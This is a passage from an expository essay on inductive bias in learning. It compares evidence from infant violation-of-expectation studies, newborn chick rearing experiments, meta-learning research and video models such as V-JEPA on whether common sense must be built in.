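The number of examples the formula gives is sufficient, but a learner that could choose its own examples might need only 20, if each answer ruled out half of the remaining list. The formula also shows why a learner needs some bias. If the machine at the red light registered twenty yes-or-no conditions instead of four, there would be about a million situations, and a learner that considered every possible rule about them would have a list of 2^(2^20) rules. The sufficient number would then be 14.5 million examples, about 14 times the number of situations.

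A bias can give each rule h a starting weight P(h) instead of excluding some rules entirely. The weights add up to one, and ln(1/P(h)) takes the place of ln|H|. A rule with a weight of one in a billion would need about 475 examples, not many more than the 338 above. A soft bias like this suits common sense better than a hard one, because a driver who thinks parades unlikely can still recognise one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) draw a similar conclusion from language models in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. They argue that the success of these models is not evidence against innate biases in people, but does count against the view that the biases needed for learning language must be specific to language and absolute.

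### What an instruction presupposes

Twenty bits are enough to name a rule only if teacher and learner already have the same list of rules in the same order. In ordinary life, a shared language and the concepts behind it serve as that list. Hearing "There must be a parade" saves a driver a lot of trouble, but only if the driver already knows what a parade is and that it closes streets. The hint must also be correct. If it eliminates the correct rule, no number of further examples can restore it, which is another reason to prefer soft biases.

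In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested how teaching depends on shared concepts. A player steered a robot around a screen for ten eight-second rounds, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but couldn't see the point values. After each round, a teacher who could see the values either typed messages to the player or played the round as a demonstration. Some teachers saw the same shapes and colours as the player, while others saw only the point values.

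Teachers who shared the player's view could type things like "pink is high positive", and their players averaged 100 points. Teachers who saw only the values commented on particular objects ("first one was -7"), and their players averaged 59, the same as people who had no teacher. Demonstration worked about equally well in both cases, with averages of 98 and 105. Players who could see the values averaged 168, far more than players who learned from either kind of teaching.

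*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, compared teaching by messages with teaching by demonstrations. The objects differed in color, shape and filling, which gave eight kinds. Each kind could be good or bad, so there were 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Both methods taught simple rules well, but messages taught complex rules better. After demonstrations, learners tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. This looks like the simplicity bias, since a demonstration gives learners only a handful of examples and they choose the simplest rule that fits. When the researchers hid the colors and shapes from the teachers, messages lost their advantage, while demonstrations worked as well as before.

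These are short games with strangers, and the rules were deliberately arbitrary, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to common sense. The dependence on prior concepts should carry over, because instructions by their nature rely on concepts the learner already has. Instruction takes little effort when the learner has the right concepts and is almost useless otherwise.

### How much the genome can hold

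If a learner must start with a bias, in animals some of it presumably comes from evolution. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most of it does. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves no time to learn these skills, however clever the learning algorithm. On this account, animals are born with brain wiring that already produces much of their behavior and lets them learn the rest quickly.

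But the human genome is too small to list the brain's wiring, by five or six orders of magnitude. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, puts the genome at about 10^9 bits. The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and a list of the connections between them would take at least 10^15 bits. That is 100,000 bits per neuron, enough to name about 3,000 partners at 33 bits each. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, whose wiring would take about 90,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 200 million bits. A worm could therefore inherit its whole wiring diagram, but a person must inherit rules for growing one, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours".

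Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because only patterns that apply widely would get through it. His example is the map of space in a rat's brain. The tendency to form such maps is innate and appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest, but the rat has to learn the layout of each place.

The genome is too small to specify each connection in the brain, but it could still hold innate content. An assertion such as (genls Person Animal), which links three terms from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 50 bits. At that size, Cyc's first million assertions would take up about a twentieth of the genome. Nobody thinks that genes encode sentences, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body. But a few dozen general assumptions about objects or agents would take up hardly any room, so the bottleneck argument can't settle whether people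 are born with them.

Shuvaev and colleagues built a working model of the idea. They trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to reproduce the large one's weights. The genome received only the labels of the two neurons in each connection and had to produce that connection's weight. The researchers replaced the large network's weights with these approximations, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle. With weights generated by a genome 322 times smaller than itself, the large network recognised 94% of digits before any further training. It recognised about 98% after full training from random weights, and about 10% with random weights alone.

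The inherited ability was narrow. The network learned to classify pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn digits. In a second experiment, with color photographs and a deeper network, the inherited early layers, which usually respond to simple features, gave the network a head start on photographs of house numbers, while the inherited last layers slowed it down. So a bottleneck does not by itself make knowledge general, and what passes through it seems to depend on how varied the original task was.

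### Architecture and starting weights

Shuvaev and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and transmitted only the starting weights. This raises a question about Brachman and Levesque's third problem. If a learner must begin with something, does it matter whether that something is in the architecture or the weights? Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*.

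Meta-learning means training on many small tasks so that the next one becomes easy. In one version, the network starts each task from the same weights, takes one training step on a few examples, and is then tested on new examples from the same task. The starting weights, and the size and direction of the step, are adjusted to improve the average test score. Over thousands of tasks, the starting weights come to reflect what the tasks have in common. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns one visual category after another. If the categories always depend on shape, the system develops a bias towards shape. The same architecture develops a bias towards color if the same examples are given labels that depend on color.

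Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 networks of four kinds. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, with no assumptions about the input. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over an image. An LSTM processes its input in order and keeps a running memory, and a transformer, the design behind most language models, can relate any part of its input to any other. For comparison, the researchers also trained each kind from random weights.

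On a task of learning categories such as "red and striped" from five labelled pictures, the networks with random starting weights scored between 64% and 72% after 200 training steps, depending on the architecture. With meta-learned weights all four scored between 82% and 86% after a single step. A harder task was to sort handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each, where guessing would score 5%:

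| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer's score rose from near chance to close to that of the convolutional network, which engineers designed for images. That is strong evidence that starting weights can supply much of what people credit to architecture. But the LSTM still scored poorly. When the earlier experience was less varied (last column), the convolutional network lost five points and the transformer lost 34, so a suitable architecture matters most when past experience is limited.

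In the third task, the networks had to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy samples. When the researchers meta-trained them on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested them on 21 to 40, all four architectures failed. With numbers in binary and a noisy sample for every input, the meta-trained LSTM had an average squared error of 113, against 38 for an LSTM that took one step from random weights. Even with a sample for every input, the meta-trained LSTM still produced a curve like those from meta-training, which shows that an inherited bias can be worse than none when new tasks differ from earlier ones.

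This counts against the claim that the architecture for common sense must be innate, at least if "architecture" means how a network's parts connect. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a learner has to go well beyond its earlier tasks. Dealing with the stuck light falls under that exception. The study provides little evidence about architecture in Brachman and Levesque's sense, the machinery of control. All the networks were small, each task was clearly identified, and no network had to notice that a familiar situation had become strange.

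The result matters for teaching after the fact because, in terms of the sample bound, pretraining has already weighted a model's list of rules. Griffiths and colleagues treat pretraining as a form of meta-learning because predicting varied text prepares a model to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random weights needed about 20,000.

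### The argument over built-in structure

Gary Marcus wants far more built in than this. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he disputed DeepMind's claim that its program AlphaZero had mastered Go and chess from a blank slate, pointing out that its designers had supplied the rules, a method for searching ahead through possible moves, and a convolutional network. He thinks a general system should start with, among other things, representations of objects, a distinction between kinds and individuals, causality, and a way to weigh costs against benefits.

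The following year Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. *The Bitter Lesson* argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook them. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent things like objects and space. He argued that they should build in only the methods that can discover such things.

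Cyc's history fits Sutton's account well. So does the later history of convolution. Sutton accepted convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems keep, but transformers, which lack it, have since taken over much of computer vision. AlphaZero, however, needed built-in game rules and search, and Sutton lists search as a good method. Marcus and Sutton agree more than their tone suggests that something must be built in, but they disagree about whether it should include knowledge of the world.

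Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues gave the best-known argument for building in some common sense in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They compared people with a program that had learned the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo. The program had the equivalent of 924 hours of play, while the people had about two hours and could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest score possible. Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to what they called start-up software, meaning an early understanding of physical objects and other people's goals, along with the ability to build causal explanations and combine familiar parts in new ways. They did not insist that this software came from evolution, and their argument would still hold if children learned it very early.

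This leaves room for Sutton's view, because early learning is still learning. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe reinforcement-learning agents that, after training on billions of varied tasks, learn new ones as efficiently as people do. They also warn against treating a network's failure on simple data as proof that the missing ability must be innate. In one experiment, two networks learned from the same instructions in a simulated world. The one that acted in the world handled new combinations of words perfectly, while the one that only classified screenshots did much worse. In another, a general vision model trained to recognise both faces and objects developed specialised face-processing parts, like those in the human brain, without anyone building them in. Many older failures may have been due to the data, though billions of tasks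 is far more than a child experiences.

Zador's argument could reconcile the two camps. Evolution is itself a long search that has already produced whatever an infant starts with, so people can have rich innate structure even if Sutton is right that engineers should not write such structure by hand.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Sutton applied the same criticism to language models. They argued that a system that learns from human text inherits human limits, and that one trained on the thinking of several thousand years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits. They proposed that future agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world rather than from people's opinions. Their example is AlphaProof, which studied about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs written by people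 and then generated about 100 million more itself.

AlphaProof used a program that could check every step, so its reward was exact and easy to compute. Common-sense tasks rarely have such a reward. A car can't try a hundred million ways of dealing with a parade, and it is hard to define a numerical reward for choosing a different grocery shop. Learning by trial and error would still help with what people can't state, but it is less suited to rare events, where one sentence from someone who has experienced one can replace many trials.

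Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, take a position between these. They argue that rules, logic and grammar still describe the problems minds solve well, but that minds need not contain them, because neural networks without such built-in rules now show much of the flexible recombination and quick learning once thought to require them. However, those networks learned from the output of rule-governed systems, such as language and computer code, so the structure that Marcus wants to build in may reach them through their training data. Griffiths and colleagues concede that this takes trillions of words, compared with an estimated 10 to 100 million for a child, and that small changes such as misspellings can still disrupt a model's behaviour. Networks trained on child-sized amounts of text, or on video recorded at a child's eye level, do not yet show these abilities strongly.

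## What infants and newborn animals know early

If people are born with some idea of objects or of other minds, it should show before experience could have taught it to them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought the evidence was against an inborn idea of objects. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months didn't try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that young infants do not yet have object permanence, the idea that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight, and that children build up this idea by acting on things.

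Finding a toy under a cloth takes two actions in the right order, though, and an infant might know where the toy is but be unable to plan them. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) therefore designed a test that only required infants to look, reported in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*.

### The rotating screen

Each of the 21 infants, who were on average five months and 12 days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor, hinged like a drawbridge. At first it kept swinging up and over through 180 degrees and back until the infant was bored, meaning that looking time over three trials in a row had dropped to half of what it was over the first three. This took about seven trials.

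The experimenters then stood a bright yellow box behind the screen. The infant could see it while the screen lay flat and lost sight of it as the screen rose. In the possible event, the screen rose 120 degrees, met the box, stopped and came back down. In the impossible event it kept going through the space where the box stood, completed its 180 degrees, and returned to reveal the box unharmed. (The trick was a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage with no box behind the screen. The experimenters switched the lights from one stage to the other in mid-swing.)

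Two observers watched the infant's face through peepholes and held down a button whenever the infant was looking. They couldn't see the stage and didn't know which event came first. They agreed 93% of the time. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row, or after two minutes.

The impossible event repeated the swing that had already bored the infants, while the possible event showed a new, shorter one. An infant who had forgotten the box should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible one on all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004, so a preference that strong would occur by chance in about four of every 10,000 such experiments). In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, where neither swing could hit it, and the infants had no overall preference.

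This design became known as violation of expectation. Infants see one event that fits an expectation and one that breaks it. If the controls are good, reliably longer looking at the second event is evidence that they had the expectation (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009, *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*). Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the screen test with younger infants and found the same preference at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among those who had got bored quickly.

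### Surprise or familiarity

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling argued in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (2000) that the infants might simply have preferred a familiar sight. Infants who are still taking something in often look longer at it than at something new, and the impossible event contained the familiar swing.

They put the argument as a small model. An infant's looking time starts from a general level L. It goes up by CS if the screen's motion differs from the one the infant got used to and down by CS if it is the same. It goes up or down by CB in the same way, depending on whether a block has appeared or disappeared. It also goes up by P if the event is impossible and down by P if it is possible. CS is negative for an infant who prefers what is familiar. For infants who got used to the full swing with no block:

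impossible event: L − CS + CB + P

possible event: L + CS + CB − P

difference: 2P − 2CS

The infants in the 1985 experiment looked longer at the impossible event. They may have been surprised by it (a positive P), or they may have preferred the swing they had already seen (a negative CS), and the experiment can't show which. Their difference in looking time is 2P − 2CS, but for infants who first get used to the short swing stopping at the block, it is 2P + 2CS. Averaging the two groups' differences cancels CS and leaves 2P.

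Bogartz and colleagues ran this fuller design with 36 infants and found that looking depended on what was new or familiar, with no sign that impossibility mattered. In a second experiment, 52 infants first saw a swing with no block either three or seven times, and those who saw it three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

The objection is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Infants in the 1985 control experiment got used to the same full swing, so they should also have preferred the familiar event. Only those who saw the full swing first did so, and only on the first pair of trials. The general problem of interpreting looking times is still unsolved. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at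 once. They write that longer looking could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely show which. The consortium is now studying when infants switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new. Until researchers know this, a single looking-time result deserves only moderate trust.

### The core knowledge hypothesis

Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on the screen study, went on to develop the core knowledge hypothesis. It holds that infants start with several systems, each with its own built-in assumptions, and that later learning builds on them. She described systems for objects, agents (things that act for a purpose), places and number, and later added one for social partners.

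The earliest evidence concerns objects. *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments in which infants of three and five months saw two objects touching each other. When the objects moved separately, the infants treated them as two things. When the objects stayed still or moved together, the infants treated them as one, even though they differed in colour, texture and shape. This suggests that young infants define an object by what moves together. In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds something that vanished behind one narrow screen and emerged from behind another without crossing the gap between them. The infants' looking afterwards suggested that they took this to involve two objects. The rotating-screen experiment adds evidence that five-month-olds also assume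 solid things do not pass through each other.

The classic results on agents and number come from infants of about six months. Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one toy. They then looked longer when the hand reached for a different toy than when it took a new path to the same one. Fei Xu and Spelke found that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. The best-known evidence on places comes from children of 18 to 24 months. Linda Hermer and Spelke covered the children's eyes and turned them around. The children then looked for a hidden toy according to the shape of the room and ignored the colour of its walls.

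Piaget's successors, the constructivists, hold that children build such ideas out of experience. They can accept every result above and reply that infants learn quickly, since knowledge that appears early need not be innate. At about ten waking hours a day, an infant of five months and 12 days has been looking at the world for more than 1,600 hours, and has watched people, pets and objects go behind other things and come out again. Testing younger infants can't settle the question, because newborn humans can do hardly anything that an experimenter could measure, and researchers may not raise a child in an empty room to control what it sees.

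### Chicks that have seen only what the experimenter chose

Researchers can control what a chick sees from the time it hatches. Chicks walk on the day they hatch, and they imprint, which means they become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and try to stay near it. A chick's position therefore shows what it recognises. In a method called controlled rearing, Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with screens for walls, where the only object it sees is on the screens.

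In a 2013 experiment, each chick spent its first week with one virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, it chose between that object and an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, while the unfamiliar object always appeared from the range the chick knew. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore a closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen, but 87% of the chicks still reliably recognised the familiar object.

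Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, used the method on Piaget's question. Eight chicks spent four days with an object that never went behind anything. On the fifth day, they began to see it disappear. In some trials it moved behind one of two screens. In others a screen slid in front of it and carried it to the side, so the chicks had to work out the object's location from the screen's movement. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier trials, and seven of the eight did so in the harder ones.

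The second experiment was an attempt to teach chicks that object permanence is false. Four chicks lived in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, without being seen crossing the gap. They watched thousands of these events and no normal ones. Four others lived in a world where the object always came back from behind the same screen. When the object then went behind a screen and stayed hidden, all eight chicks searched behind that screen.

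Suppose a learner that follows Bayes' rule starts out thinking the strange rule is a billion times less likely than the normal one, and each event is only twice as likely under the strange rule. It should change its mind after about 30 events, since 2 multiplied by itself 30 times is about a billion. The chicks kept their bias after thousands of events, so it counts as a hard bias by the standards of the previous section.

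Each world had only four chicks, though each chick took part in many trials. The chicks in the second experiment may also have followed a simpler rule, such as going to the last place they saw the object. The sliding-screen trials count against that rule, because the object vanished in the middle of the room and the chicks went to the side. Those trials don't exclude other simple rules, such as following whatever screen covered the object.

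Experience still mattered. Wood and colleagues point out that chicks raised with an object that jumps about in plain view do develop impaired object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks seem to start with an expectation that objects persist, but to need ordinary visual experience to maintain it.

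An expectation can be present at hatching without being spelled out in the genes. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Each wave is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that a learning rule that links events close together in time could turn those waves into an expectation about objects. They also suggest that the learning period may then close, which would explain why later evidence changes so little. On this account, the chick is innately equipped in that it hatches with useful starting weights, but it learned those weights inside the egg. The genome would need to encode only the waves and the learning rule, which would fit easily through Zador's genomic bottleneck.

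### Neural networks raised in the same chambers

Another advantage of the chick's controlled chamber is that a programmer can simulate it. If a network learns in that simulation, differences between the network and the chick can't be due to the network having seen more of the world.

The machines performed poorly in the first comparison. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 simulated agents in copies of the 2013 chambers. Each agent had a camera, could move and turn, and used reinforcement learning with rewards it generated itself.

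| | Chicks | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to stay near the object rather than a blank wall | 100% | 37% |
| Time spent near the object (chance is 50%) | 88% | 59% |
| Recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

A further 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen. The agents also varied widely, although they all started with the same learning rules, while the chicks turned out much alike. But the agents' failure may have had more to do with motivation than perception. All three reward schemes that Pak and colleagues tried rewarded novelty, which is an odd way to model chicks because they seek out the familiar object.

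Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, from the same laboratory, left out motivation. They moved a camera through the virtual chambers and trained networks on the unlabeled images it collected. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top to tell the two objects apart, testing it on angles it had not seen. A 10-layer convolutional network did best, scoring 60% before training and 89% after. A 34-layer network scored 76% with random weights, because its design already suits images, and gained only about four points from training. Transformers, which lack this advantage, also learned the task and matched or exceeded the chicks.

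Most of the networks that learned by linking images close together in time did well and poorly on the same angles as the chicks, which is the strongest evidence that the networks resembled chicks. The largest training set held 80,000 images, which Pandey and colleagues equate to about four hours of a chick's life.

The networks had more help than the chicks, because the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the unfamiliar object. When Pandey and colleagues trained the classifier on a single range of angles, scores fell but stayed well above chance. In a version without labels, the convolutional network and three of the four transformers still reconstructed the familiar object better.

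General-purpose networks learned to recognise objects from new angles after seeing one object in a white room. For that ability, this refutes the long-standing nativist argument that a newborn's view of the world is too poor to learn from without rich built-in structure. The networks' success doesn't show that chicks learn the same way. Pandey and colleagues also didn't test object permanence, where the most striking result is that chicks did not learn from experience.

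### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence for an early moral or social sense comes from a puppet show. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a climber who tried and failed to get up a steep hill. One character pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Other researchers suspected that infants might simply like whichever character was paired with the climber's bouncing at the top of the hill. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal, and argued that infants' preferences depended on the social cue. But Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin,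 and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then ran the test in 37 laboratories as part of ManyBabies, with Hamlin among the researchers. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, 567 of whom gave usable data. When a climber was trying to get up the hill, 49% of the infants chose the helper. When an inanimate object replaced the climber, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance.

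The same consortium did confirm, in 67 laboratories, that infants prefer the sing-song speech many adults use with babies. For the hill study, McMillan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the preference does not exist, the procedure fails to bring it out, or the pandemic interfered. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports some evidence for the preference. In that study, 11-month-olds looked more at a helper in a different story, about a ball, though a second experiment with characters who behaved inconsistently gave mixed results.

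Even if the original finding had held up, it would not have shown that a social sense is innate, because six months is long enough to learn that being helped is pleasant. There is now little reason to think that most six-month-olds prefer helpers at all. The failure to replicate doesn't weaken Woodward's finding about goals, since an infant can expect a person to keep reaching for the same toy without approving of anyone. But it leaves the social part of core knowledge with much weaker support than the part about objects, which matters because much of common sense concerns people.

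### Whether a machine needs the same start

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, made the comparison using ordinary childhood experience instead of an empty chamber. They trained a network from scratch on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children, which is about three months of waking life. The network was given one frame and a tenth of another taken less than half a second later, and learned to fill in the rest. Without any labelled examples, it could then tell which of two points was further away and pick out objects about as well as some systems trained on outlines that people had drawn. On most kinds of test, it also predicted with nearly 100% accuracy what happens when a hand pushes or lifts things. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did almost as well.

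Aw and colleagues call their position architectural nativism. They built in the network's design, its learning rule and some short programs for getting answers out of it, and the network learned the content. They add that such a package is small enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck. A follower of Spelke could fairly reply that one of those programs contains content. To find an object, it shifts one small patch of the image and checks which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. This relies on the principle in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that an object is whatever moves together, which a person wrote into the program. The network also processes only two frames at a time, so it could not have been tested for object permanence.

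Experiments on infants and chicks can show that an ability is present by a certain age, or before a certain kind of experience, but not that a machine must start with it, because there may be more than one way to acquire it. In Pandey and colleagues' networks, a deeper design and more learning could substitute for each other. A chick has to cope within days of hatching, so natural selection would favor abilities that prepare it, but an engineer can train a machine on video for as long as the budget allows. Researchers have since tested models that learn from video with violation of expectation, the method used with infants.

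## Machines that learn about objects from video

DARPA built a research programme around infant experiments of this kind. In his 2018 concept paper, Gunning set out two ways for a machine to acquire common sense. It could learn from experience, like a child, beginning with objects, agents and places. Or it could read the web, like a research librarian, and then answer questions about everyday matters. DARPA then issued a call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense*, for systems that could understand new situations, check whether their own actions were reasonable and transfer what they had learned to new domains.

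The librarian-like systems would be measured against an average adult on general-knowledge tests from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the child-like systems against milestones from the first 18 months of life, such as expecting an unsupported object to fall. Gunning proposed testing the child-like systems at three levels: predicting what happens next, learning the properties of a new object, and solving a problem. Teams could build in an initial model of objects or have their systems learn everything from scratch, so the programme left open whether such knowledge is innate.

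### How the child-like systems did

The evaluators included psychologists who study infants. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Most of their early tests adapted the violation-of-expectation method to machines: a system watched a short computer-generated scene and labelled it plausible or implausible. The teams could generate practice scenes, but these had to be plausible and leave out some of the shapes and movements used in the tests. Infants, similarly, have experience of the world before they come to the laboratory but have not seen the experiment.

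One test, for continuity, showed an object crossing a room. In the implausible version, the object vanished briefly on the way. Moore and colleagues varied how the object moved (straight across, across while coming nearer or going further away, or in an arc), whether screens hid part of its path, and whether the system had trained on that object. Each combination had a plausible and an implausible version, making 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of scene, so a pattern of failures could help identify the cause.

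Moore and colleagues describe patterns of error and give no overall scores. On plausible scenes, the systems did better when nothing hid the object and when it moved in a straight path rather than an arc. Some systems handled unfamiliar objects much better than others did. All of them were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than the reverse, a bias that had appeared in every test of objects up to that point. Such a system detects many violations partly because it labels so many scenes implausible. DARPA (2022) instead highlighted robots that had improved after training only in simulation, which is useful but doesn't show that a machine has reached an infant's milestones.

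The evaluators also planned tests in which a system had to act, because even children can fail to act on what they know. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a barrier, yet two-year-olds asked to find a falling object reach for the place it would land if the barrier weren't there. A machine could likewise label scenes correctly and still search in the wrong place.

Researchers at IBM, MIT and Harvard built a separate test about agents and tried two kinds of model on it. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) concludes that to match people, a model must "acquire or have built-in" representations of how agents plan. That wording leaves open Brachman and Levesque's question about innateness.

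### How V-JEPA learns and how researchers measure its surprise

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, learns without labels, text or any rule about objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe its training, which repeats these steps:

1. A program takes a clip of up to three seconds, cuts it into small blocks (16 by 16 pixels and two frames long) and hides large areas of the picture for the whole clip.
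2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are the model's representation of them.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these numbers to predict the representation of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the representation that the predictor should have produced.
5. The training program adjusts the encoder and predictor to make the difference smaller.

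If f is the encoder, p the predictor and g the slow copy, the loss is

L = | p(f(visible blocks)) − g(hidden blocks) |

where the bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. After each step the copy moves a little towards the encoder:

g ← α·g + (1 − α)·f

With α at 0.999, for example, it moves a thousandth of the way.

A model that predicts pixels has to guess every detail, including the flicker of leaves in the wind. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep useful ones, such as the direction a ball is rolling. But the encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same representation. The slow copy discourages this. Garrido and colleagues also stop training early, because the encoders partly collapse this way when the learning rate becomes very small.

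To measure surprise, researchers freeze the weights and show the model the first C frames of a stretch of video. The model predicts the representation of the next M frames, and the surprise is its error:

S = | p(f(first C frames)) − g(next M frames) |

On the IntPhys test, C and M total 16 frames, or about two seconds. The program moves this window along the video two frames at a time and averages the errors. Given two videos that match except for an impossible event in one, it picks the video with the higher average error as the impossible one. Guessing would be right half the time.

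### What V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos. On IntPhys, which has computer-generated scenes such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, V-JEPA was right 98% of the time. It scored 66% on GRASP, which has simulated scenes covering ten physical properties, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes of real objects. Networks of the same design with random weights scored near chance. A model that predicts pixels and two language models of the time that could process video also scored near chance.

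The margins were small, however. On IntPhys pairs about object permanence, the average surprise was around 0.56, and it was about 0.008 higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. A difference that small is still useful because the two videos are otherwise identical. For judging a video on its own, the highest surprise at any moment worked better than the average. Scored that way on a separate part of IntPhys, V-JEPA matched or beat online workers on every property. Garrido and colleagues chose the value of C that gave the best score for each property, so their figures show the model's best performance. With one value of C for all properties, it did somewhat worse but stayed above chance.

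V-JEPA's knowledge was uneven. Five smaller versions, trained on instructional videos from the web, averaged 86% on object permanence in IntPhys and 98% on support in GRASP, compared with 51% and 58% for the random networks. They did not reliably beat the random networks on collisions, on whether objects keep their colour, or on solidity (that one object can't pass through another). Infants in the rotating-screen experiment seemed to expect solidity at five months. Some of these failures may come from limited memory, since V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, and the solidity and gravity tests in InfLevel-lab depend on an earlier video that introduces the objects. Collisions may also be too rare in the training videos.

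The instructional videos add up to about 15 years of footage. Garrido and colleagues also trained a version on 128 hours of it, about two weeks of a baby's waking life, and it still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. But they kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video, so this model saw each hour about 2,000 times, far more repetition than any infant gets. The kind of video also mattered. A model trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance.

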